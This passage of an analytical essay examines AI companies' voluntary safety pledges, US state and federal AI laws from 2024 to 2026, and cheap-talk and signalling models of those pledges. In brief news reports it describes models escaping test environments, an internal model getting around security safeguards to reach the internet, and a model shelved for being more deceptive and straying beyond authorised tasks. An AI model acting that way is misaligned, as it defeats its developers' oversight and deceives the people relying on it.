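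Unlike the EU part of this proposal, the federal part was not backed by law. It would have let a company satisfy California by making an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the AI Safety Institute), which had no power to compel testing or fine anyone. Of all the letters, this one comes closest to the forestalling model, because under its proposal a state would accept a voluntary agreement in place of a legal duty. California did not accept the proposal in that form. SB 53 lets the state recognise an equivalent federal standard only for incident reporting. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it.

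New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It takes effect in January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the signed version, which was weaker than the one the legislature had passed. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), negotiators removed a requirement for outside audits after months of talks "featuring heavy industry influence".

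Illinois restored the audits in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The act requires the leading developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes it as modelled substantially on the Californian and New York laws, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The bill still went further than any other American law on frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported it, while a trade association representing other AI companies opposed it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the Illinois House passed the bill unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, and concludes that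 the three states have created "essentially a national framework".

| Measure | Outcome | Published safety policy | Outside audit | Government power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed, September 2024 | Yes | Yes | Attorney general could ask a court |
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| RAISE Act, New York | In force from January 2027 | Yes | Removed before signing | No |
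| SB 315, Illinois | In force from January 2027, audits from 2028 | Yes | Yes | No |
| FRONTIER Act, Congress | In committee | Yes | Yes | Emergency orders |

The forestalling model predicts that companies will volunteer for light duties and leave out burdensome ones. The first laws to pass left out much the same duties. They required companies to publish policies, as the leading developers already did, but did not require outside audits or give a regulator the power to halt a release.

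### Attempts to displace the state laws

As the states acted, much of the industry turned to federal preemption. In March 2025 OpenAI suggested to the Trump administration that companies working voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state rules. This was another attempt to trade voluntary cooperation for a legal exemption, and it would have applied to all the states at once.

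In Congress, supporters of preemption tried to attach a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money. It also reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

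The case for these measures was mostly about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this would come from extra tax revenue as AI was adopted faster, an estimate that rested on the CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The association also opposed individual bills. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it.

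Preemption could help the companies more than stopping a single bill, because it would override laws that had already passed. So far it has mostly failed. The December order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 were all still law in December 2026.

### The voluntary framework of June 2026

Federal policy on frontier models meanwhile remained voluntary. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June Trump signed an order telling agencies to agree a voluntary framework with developers, under which companies would submit their most capable models to the government up to 30 days before public release. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or advance clearance. The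 fact sheet contrasts Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with a president "working hand-in-hand with American industry".

This is the official document in this history that most clearly presents cooperation with companies as preferable to regulation. It does not show that the companies' earlier cooperation persuaded the administration, which had opposed AI regulation from the beginning.

The government then kept the framework secret. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended a meeting in Washington on 4 August to review the draft, and that only participating companies would learn the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for its most important technology. Americans for Responsible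 Innovation (ARI, 2026) organised a letter asking for publication. Its 28 signatories, ranging from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture". Secrecy also undermines the economic case for voluntary action, which depends on the public being able to see how much it gets from that action.

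It is disputed whether the arrangement is really voluntary. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market until the company had worked with officials on security. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to do so. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress concludes that the government now runs a de facto licensing system without explicit authority from Congress.

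The think tank is a critic of the administration, but OpenAI's announcement supports its account of that launch. The episode fits the theory's claim that voluntary schemes need a threat behind them. The threat here came from an official who could act within days, and it led to the delay of a major commercial release at the government's request, which pledges had not achieved. Because the companies were under this pressure, their cooperation in the summer of 2026 is a poor guide to what they would do without it.

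### The FRONTIER Act

The most ambitious federal bill began as an attempt to combine safety rules with preemption. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Obernolte and Trahan revised the draft over seven weeks and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July.

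The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would place more duties on larger developers. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. Those that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and earned more than $50 million, would also have to publish a safety framework, comply with it and pay for an annual audit. The bill would forbid the developer and its auditor from holding a financial interest in each other.

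The top tier, for companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would face a stricter check. Each company would have to hire a verification organisation, licensed by the government and independent of the industry, to judge whether its precautions were adequate. This goes beyond the Illinois audits, because the verifier would assess the safety framework itself as well as the company's compliance with it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office defines precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. Violating a suspension order could cost the company $10 million a day.

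In exchange, states could no longer impose new duties on developers concerning audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. According to the summary, this clause was aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

The bill won praise from people who had disliked the draft. *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Lori Trahan's office, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though Bullock also saw flaws in it and thought it would be hard to pass. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. None of the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted was an AI developer or the Forum.

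On 19 November Trahan announced a revision. According to Broadband Breakfast, federal law would now set a minimum standard, and any state law that protected the public better would remain in force. Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) that the revision also added a new category of catastrophic risk, from AI systems that improve themselves. These changes strengthened the bill and removed most of what the industry stood to gain from it. The original bill has three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), but it was still in committee in December and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

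The day before Trahan's announcement, a report commissioned by Newsom called for mandatory safety standards, independent monitors inside AI labs and state power to order emergency shutdowns. California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, said he would work with the legislature on the recommendations starting in January.

### Who did the lobbying

The Forum is almost absent from these disputes. It says it does not lobby, and it was not among the 14 organisations that signed the California Chamber's request for a veto. Neither that request nor OpenAI's letters of 2024 and 2025 mentioned the Forum. When companies and trade groups wanted proof of responsible behaviour, they cited agreements with governments, above all the White House commitments. This makes sense, because a promise to a president impresses a state governor more than membership of a trade body does. The evidence for forestalling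 regulation therefore concerns the pledges much more than the Forum.

The Forum's members also lobby heavily as individual companies. In US federal disclosures, OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta, which has many other interests in Washington, spent about $24 million in 2024. Companies report only a quarterly total and a list of subjects, so it is not possible to tell from the filings how much they spent on opposing safety rules and how much on chips, copyright or government contracts.

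Election spending is easier to interpret because the groups receiving the money state their aims. Leading the Future, a political committee launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, favours a single national policy over state rules. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Meta has set up its own political committees.

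Members of the same safety body funded opposite sides in the same elections. They also disagreed over bills. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued publicly against the ten-year moratorium that much of the industry wanted. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI backed Illinois's SB 3444, which would shield developers from liability when their models caused 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Within months, however, both companies supported SB 315 in the same legislature.

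These divisions are strong evidence that the companies do not act as one lobby with the Forum as its front, but weaker evidence that no company is trying to forestall regulation. In the free-riding model, one company's safety work can protect the others from a law whether or not it means to. The California Chamber could cite its members' pledges against SB 1047 even though Anthropic, which had signed the same pledges, had come to favor the bill.

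Anthropic's support for legislation has also drawn suspicion. In November 2026 a group of critics signed a statement accusing the company of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". An accusation of shaping laws is hard to reconcile with the charge that the company is preventing them.

### What would have happened otherwise

Testing the forestalling claim would require comparing existing laws with those legislators would have passed if the companies had never cooperated. Nobody can observe what they would have passed, and most bills fail anyway. The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about one in nine.

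Opponents of SB 1047, which failed, mentioned the companies' pledges in letters to the governor. The letters do not show that the pledges persuaded the governor, or that the opponents would have had a weaker case without them. The Chamber gave far more space in its letter to liability, vague definitions and the risk of driving business out of California than to the pledges.

Newsom's message did not mention pledges, but they could still have had a small effect on him. Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary programmes reduced support for regulation among government officials, who need not have been aware of the effect. A large effect on Newsom is harder to believe, because a year later he signed a law that made the same sort of promises compulsory.

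In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom wrote that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days. The legislature's other AI proposals that year dealt with problems such as deepfakes and disruption to the workforce, which lie outside the Forum's remit. So California legislated more readily on subjects that no joint safety body covered. But this could be entirely because deepfakes were already harming people and were easy to legislate against, whereas SB 1047 dealt with disasters that had not happened and would have exposed the state's most valuable companies to lawsuits.

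Most of SB 1047's duties would have started in 2025, while SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The veto of SB 1047 delayed regulation in California by about a year, and the state lost the audits, the shutdown requirement and much of the developers' exposure to lawsuits. Even if the pledges were the only cause of the veto, which is unlikely, their direct effect in the state was roughly that delay and those lost provisions. The indirect effect could be larger, because New York and Illinois modelled their laws on SB 53 and might otherwise have copied something stronger.

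The laws that made voluntary practice compulsory can support either side. Defenders can argue that companies made SB 53 possible by working out what a safety framework should contain and showing that publishing one was practical. Critics can argue that the companies' own practice became the standard, and that legislators starting from scratch would have required more. Both may be right. Even a law that requires only what companies already do has some value, because they can no longer quietly abandon the practice when the pressure eases. Illinois also went beyond existing practice by adding audits within a year of SB 53.

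Other factors explain the lack of a federal law better than the companies' pledges do. Party politics ended the one binding measure. Rivalry with China gave opponents of regulation an argument that does not depend on companies behaving well. OpenAI used it in its letters of 2024 and 2025, and the Trump administration has made American leadership in AI the centre of its policy. Much of the resistance also came from outside the joint safety bodies. Andreessen Horowitz has never belonged to the Forum, and the signatories of the California Chamber's letter included venture capitalists, advertisers and the state's land title companies. Congress has been slow to regulate technology in general, including in areas such as data privacy where no comparable safety body exists. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the closest federal test of the claim that the companies forestalled regulation,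 because opponents blocked a Senate bill on the same day.

Some legislators no longer treat voluntary agreements and laws as alternatives. After AI models began breaking out of their test environments, Bores, Scott Wiener and Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, wrote to the leading AI companies. According to Wiener's office, they asked the companies to immediately negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, verified by outside parties, and stressed that the agreement would not replace state, federal or international action.

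## Cheap talk, costly signals and the record of company pledges

When OpenAI and the California Chamber of Commerce argued against SB 1047, they asked officials to give weight to promises that nobody could enforce. Whether officials should have done so depends on how much a promise reveals about the company making it. Economists have modeled this, and there is now a record of more than three years of AI company pledges to compare with the model.

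### What a company can credibly tell a regulator

The standard model of cheap talk comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In it, someone who knows the facts advises someone who has to make a decision, and the two want somewhat different things.

Suppose a regulator must choose how strict AI rules should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The public interest requires strictness θ (theta). The regulator knows only that θ is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale, but a company that has tested its models knows θ exactly. The company wants rules of strictness θ − b, where b is the gap between its interests and the public's. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rule and the one it wants. The company can say anything without penalty, and the regulator cannot check whether it is true.

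Let b be 0.1. The regulator cannot take the company's report of θ at face value. If θ were 0.6, the company would want a rule of 0.5 and would report 0.5. A regulator who expected this would add 0.1 to every report, so the company would understate θ by more, and exact figures would soon be uninformative.

The regulator can still believe vaguer statements. Suppose the company says either that light rules will do or that strict rules are needed, and the regulator takes these to mean that θ is below or above 0.7. The regulator's best response is the middle of each range, which is 0.35 for light rules and 0.85 for strict ones. A company that knows θ is exactly 0.7 wants a rule of 0.6, halfway between the two responses, so it does not care which statement it makes. It prefers 0.35 if θ is lower and 0.85 if θ is higher. The company therefore has no reason to lie, so the regulator can believe what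 it says.

Sobel and Crawford showed that the adviser in such a model always reveals only the interval that contains the truth. Wolitzky's MIT course notes, *Lecture 4* (2024), work through the case of squared losses. If the company wants laxer rules, each interval is 4b narrower than the one below it. The widths of N intervals must add up to 1, so the top one has width (1 − 2N(N − 1)b)/N. This is positive only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1, which limits how many distinct messages are possible. When b is 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so the limit is two. When b is 0.01, the limit is seven. When b is 0.25 or more, even two are impossible, and the regulator learns nothing from what the company says.

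Both sides do worse when the regulator learns nothing from the company. The regulator then sets the rule at 0.5 and has an average loss of 0.083, while the company's average loss is 0.093. With two messages, those losses fall to 0.031 and 0.041. A reputation for self-interest therefore hurts a company, because nobody believes it even when it is telling the truth.

The call for strict rules is also the more informative statement, because it places θ in a range 0.3 wide, while the claim that light rules will do leaves a range of 0.7. By this reasoning, California's officials should have learned more from Anthropic's judgment that the benefits of SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs than from OpenAI's praise for voluntary commitments. But this assumes that Anthropic would have preferred looser rules. If its critics are right that it gains from regulation, its bias runs the other way, and its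 support for a bill is the statement officials should discount.

The model also contains an argument for self-regulation. Suppose the regulator lets the company choose its own strictness, subject to a legal minimum of 0.1. The company will usually choose θ − 0.1, so the public's average loss is slightly under 0.01, less than a third of the loss when the regulator decides on the company's advice. Wolitzky's notes give this as the best arrangement of its kind. It works because the loss from an error of 0.1 is small compared with the benefit of using everything the company knows. The regulator must know roughly how large b is, and the company must carry out the rules it chooses.

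### What rivals reveal when they disagree

A regulator can consult more than one company. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied a decision-maker who consults two informed experts in turn. They found that consulting the second expert brings no benefit when both are biased in the same direction, but consulting both always helps when their biases are opposed. In that case, letting the experts rebut each other may bring out the whole truth.

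AI companies probably share a bias about how strict the rules should be overall, so ten of them saying that light rules are enough is not much better evidence than one saying it. Their biases differ on rules that would affect their competitors. A company that sells access to a closed model may want tight controls on models that anyone can download, while a company that gives its models away wants the opposite.

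Marco Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found that a regulator can do better still when it has several questions to settle. Suppose company A wants security rules that are 0.1 too lax but agrees with the public about testing, and company B wants testing rules that are 0.1 too lax but agrees with the public about security. The regulator can ask A about testing and B about security. Neither company gains by lying about its subject, so the regulator learns the truth about both. According to Wolitzky, this extends to almost any pair of biases, as long as they do not point along the same line.

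Now suppose A and B meet beforehand. A offers to understate the need for testing by 0.05 if B does the same for security. Each loses a little on the subject where it agreed with the public and gains more on the other. Across the two subjects, each company's total loss falls from 0.01 to 0.005, while the public's rises from zero to 0.005. A regulator who suspected the deal would have to discount both reports.

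A joint position has a similar effect even if nobody intends to deceive. If the companies take a single position and want laxer rules on both subjects, the regulator can still learn which subject needs stricter rules, but it can learn only roughly, if at all, how strict the rules should be overall. It can no longer play one company's interests against another's.

Battaglini's result is fragile. Wolitzky notes that full honesty can fail when only some combinations of facts are possible, and considers partial disclosure more realistic. The Forum's members have also continued to make their own public statements, as Anthropic and OpenAI did on SB 1047 and SB 3444. The risk is greater on technical questions, such as how to test for a dangerous ability, where a Forum publication may be the only statement its members make.

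### When an action is convincing

The idea of a costly signal comes from Michael Spence (1973), who explained in *Job Market Signaling* how a degree could reveal ability to employers even if it taught nothing useful, as long as able students found it easier to get.

Suppose an action earns a company trust worth 10, but costs a careful company 4 and a careless one 15. Letting in outside inspectors might work this way, because both companies have to provide desks and staff time, but the careless one also has to fix what the inspectors find. The careful company gains 6 by acting and the careless one would lose 5, so only careful companies act, and observers can tell them apart.

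Membership of a safety body that costs either company 1 does not show which one is careful. If observers took membership as proof of care, both companies would gain 9 by joining, so both would join and membership would prove nothing. If half of all companies are careful, observers might give each member an average amount of trust, say 5. Each would still gain 4 by joining, and a company that stayed out would look suspicious, so every company might join without observers learning which ones are careful.

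Raising the cost for both companies does not solve this problem. If the action cost both companies 9, both would take it, and if it cost both 12, neither would. The cost must be below 10 for the careful company and above 10 for the careless one. Equal costs can work only if the companies value trust differently, for instance because one plans to sell to hospitals for decades and the other hopes for a quick sale. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) builds on earlier work showing that even deliberate waste can allow talk to convey more information.

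The Forum requires applicants to pay fees and show evidence that their internal reviews can delay a release. The fees do little to distinguish careful companies from careless ones. The evidence about reviews could help, provided that reviewers sometimes do delay releases and outsiders find out when that happens.

### Customers, staff and investors

Companies also send these signals to people who have no role in making laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for. Amodei asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, which then "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, according to the essay.

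If this is right, competition for staff could make companies safer without any threat of a law. But the recruits' statements are cheap talk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise the practice whether or not they care about it, which could mislead its rivals.

Investors became a more important audience in late 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. Investors like to hear that a company's models are powerful, while regulators may respond to the same news with new rules. These opposing reactions can make public statements more believable than private ones. Exaggerating a model's abilities to impress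 investors would alarm regulators, and playing them down to calm regulators would disappoint investors. Wolitzky notes that honesty can be the best policy for a speaker who addresses two audiences at once and is biased in opposite directions towards them.

Companies' motives are harder to infer because their signals reach several audiences. A company may accept a large cost to attract engineers or reassure hospitals, and legislators may then cite that as a reason to delay regulation.

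### The White House commitments after 18 months

Sixteen companies signed the White House commitments: seven in July 2023, eight that September, and Apple in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether the companies had kept them. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators taken from the text. For example, they divided the promise to protect model weights into three: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights.

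The researchers then looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently marked each company as meeting or not meeting each indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 judgments, and the whole team settled the rest.

The 16 companies in the study scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six companies that belonged to the Forum at the time took the top six places. Based on the study's scores for each company, they averaged 74%, against about 41% for the other ten.

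| Commitment | All 16 companies | Forum members | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% | 100% | 88% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 81% | 54% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 75% | 43% |
| Information sharing | 53% | 83% | 35% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find flaws) | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 50% | 27% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 75% | 10% |
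| Security of model weights | 23% | 44% | 10% |

The companies scored lowest on the security of model weights. Their average is 17% in the study's abstract and 23% in its detailed scores, because the abstract counts Palantir at zero and the detailed scores give it full marks. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that satisfied the researchers.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company had publicly met each of the three indicators on weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed more. The highest score, for watermarking, overstates compliance because many companies got full marks for having no image or audio models to watermark.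 Without that commitment, the overall average falls to about 47%.

If the pledges were cheap talk, companies should have kept mainly the easy ones, and that is partly what happened. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which is also good advertising. Every company got credit for joining a forum, because belonging to a government-run consortium was enough. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share private information with the government, and only they had red-teamed their models for all the listed risks.

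But cost does not explain everything. None of the 16 got credit for helping citizens understand the technology, which would have been cheap for companies of this size. The Forum's founders had copied that promise into their launch announcement. The commitments were vague and nobody had the job of checking them, so companies may have neglected some of them.

The Forum's members did comparatively well even on the more demanding commitments, but this is weak evidence that membership improved their conduct. All six members were among the seven original signatories, so the study cannot separate the effect of joining the Forum from that of signing early. Amazon and Meta had been members for only seven months when the researchers stopped collecting evidence. Companies also received a point for membership itself on one indicator, which covered forums for sharing information on risks.

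Signing was nearly useless as a signal. Companies that later scored 13% and 83% had signed the same promises, so an official who knew only that a company had signed could not have predicted whether it would score high or low. A high score also does not show that the pledge changed anything. OpenAI, the top scorer, had told Scott Wiener that the commitments reinforced what it already did. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, within six months of making a pledge, what they have done because of it.

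### The Seoul commitments and a withdrawn promise

The promises companies made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check. Sixteen companies, including all six members of the Forum at the time, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and to define in them what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

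Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so eight signatories had not kept their promise. All six Forum members had kept theirs. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their frameworks in the weeks before the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline affected their behaviour. This is better evidence that a pledge can change conduct than anything in the record of the White House commitments, and having a clear task and a deadline probably helped.

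Publishing a framework is still easier than following it. In August 2025, *Time* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking the promises it made in Seoul. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but published details of the model's safety testing only weeks later.

No signatory has had to show that it would keep the promise not to develop a model. Anthropic had made a similar promise in its 2023 safety policy, to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that such commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. The organisers of the critics' November 2026 statement cited the decision against the company, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before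 IPO* (2026).

The withdrawal fits the cheap-talk account well. The promise helped set Anthropic apart from other developers for more than two years, and the company gave it up when keeping it might have become expensive. Anyone who trusted Anthropic because of the promise overestimated how durable it was.

In Anthropic's defence, it announced the change and took the criticism, when it could have kept the promise in writing and ignored it. Competition was also a real obstacle, because a company that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to less careful rivals, and the world may be no safer. But that was just as foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise.

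### The delays of 2026

Later in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held back models or training. They gave up more by doing this than by signing a pledge, so it is a better test of whether either company is careful.

OpenAI mostly acted after something had gone wrong. Kahn (2026) reported in August that it had paused training for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that there was another OpenAI delay in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short in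 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive than earlier ones and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

Shelving a finished product is expensive, so the decision counts against the view that OpenAI's safety policies are only for show. The evidence is limited, though, because a careless company might have done the same. Customers do not want to pay for an assistant that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and another public break-in would have been costly. Given those risks, the cost of shelving the model was, in Spence's terms, low for careful and careless companies alike. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

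Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that such temporary changes of pace were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and thought companies still lacked serious preventive controls.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. Pretraining would start in January instead of November so that the company could improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, not because of an incident. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment.

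Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, but suspects that the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic is delaying one training run, but its research continues.

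Both assessments can be right. A signal's value depends on how much the sender gives up, and six weeks could cost Anthropic a great deal of revenue even if it barely slows AI progress. But Lifland's estimate also casts some doubt on how much Anthropic would give up. If research continues and the idle computing power has other uses, the company may lose much less than six weeks of progress.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the pause changed Anthropic's plans. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would now use its computing power for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic may be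 a better safeguard. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, says that METR, SecureBio and Accenture have "employee-like access" to its models. If they could confirm how the company used its computing power, and were free to publish what they found, the delay would be a much stronger signal.

Another of Anthropic's decisions had a more obvious downside for the company. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed some launches because its filters against misuse were not good enough. Customers notice when a product is late, and a company that cared little about misuse would have had no reason to wait for better filters.

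Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. The law Amodei proposes would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that the 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress.

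Free-riding explains better than forestalling why Anthropic would voluntarily do less than a quarter of what it thinks the law should require. A 90-day wait would hurt Anthropic much more if it were the only company waiting. The forestalling model would also predict this gap, but Amodei is asking for the stricter law, which a company trying to forestall it would not do. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer inadequate almost beyond words. He supposed that the dangerous period might last six generations of models, over which the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

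The timing also matters. The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut. A delay announced before the offering might have reduced what investors would pay, so by waiting, Anthropic avoided part of the cost that would have made the signal convincing. The announcement also came weeks after an election in which, according to Johnson, a backlash against AI played a large part, and after House Democrats had promised to prioritize AI regulation.

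In June, Anthropic called for a global mechanism to slow AI development. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said that the call was not genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit", a claim any chief executive could make. The November actions are better evidence than the essay, and they count modestly against Giansiracusa's prediction. Mowshowitz judges from the company's longer record that it sometimes, but not always, does the right thing despite a short-term disadvantage.

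### A proposal for shared limits

On the day Amodei announced the delay, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz reports that the limits would change over time and come with shared safety standards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the suggested yardstick was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

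The proposal required no sacrifice and binds nobody, so it is cheap talk as a message to legislators, but it could be more useful as a message to competitors. Suppose two companies each gain 4 if both slow down and 2 if both race, and a company that slows down alone gains nothing. If a company that races alone gains 3, each company does better by slowing down as long as the other does, and talking can help them agree. If it gains 5, each does better by racing whatever the other does, and promises to slow down are worthless without a way to check compliance and punish violations. If US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei remarked, the temptation to race is probably strong.

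Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. He said it would also push them towards reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding good results on tasks, so a company could make its model more capable without reaching the limit.

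Publishing the figures is a small costly signal, since rivals can learn something about Anthropic's progress from them. The disagreement over perplexity is useful to outsiders because each company knows better than any regulator which measure would restrict it least, and has an interest in exposing the flaws in a measure that favours its competitor. If the two had agreed on a measure in private before announcing it, the public might never have heard Kaplan's objections.

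### Why a public pledge is not entirely free

Defenders of pledges can object that none of them is pure cheap talk, because once a company makes a promise in public, researchers can audit it, plaintiffs can sue over it, and legislators can turn it into law. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* supports the general point by treating pure cheap talk, where lying is free, and verifiable disclosure, where lying is impossible, as two ends of a continuum.

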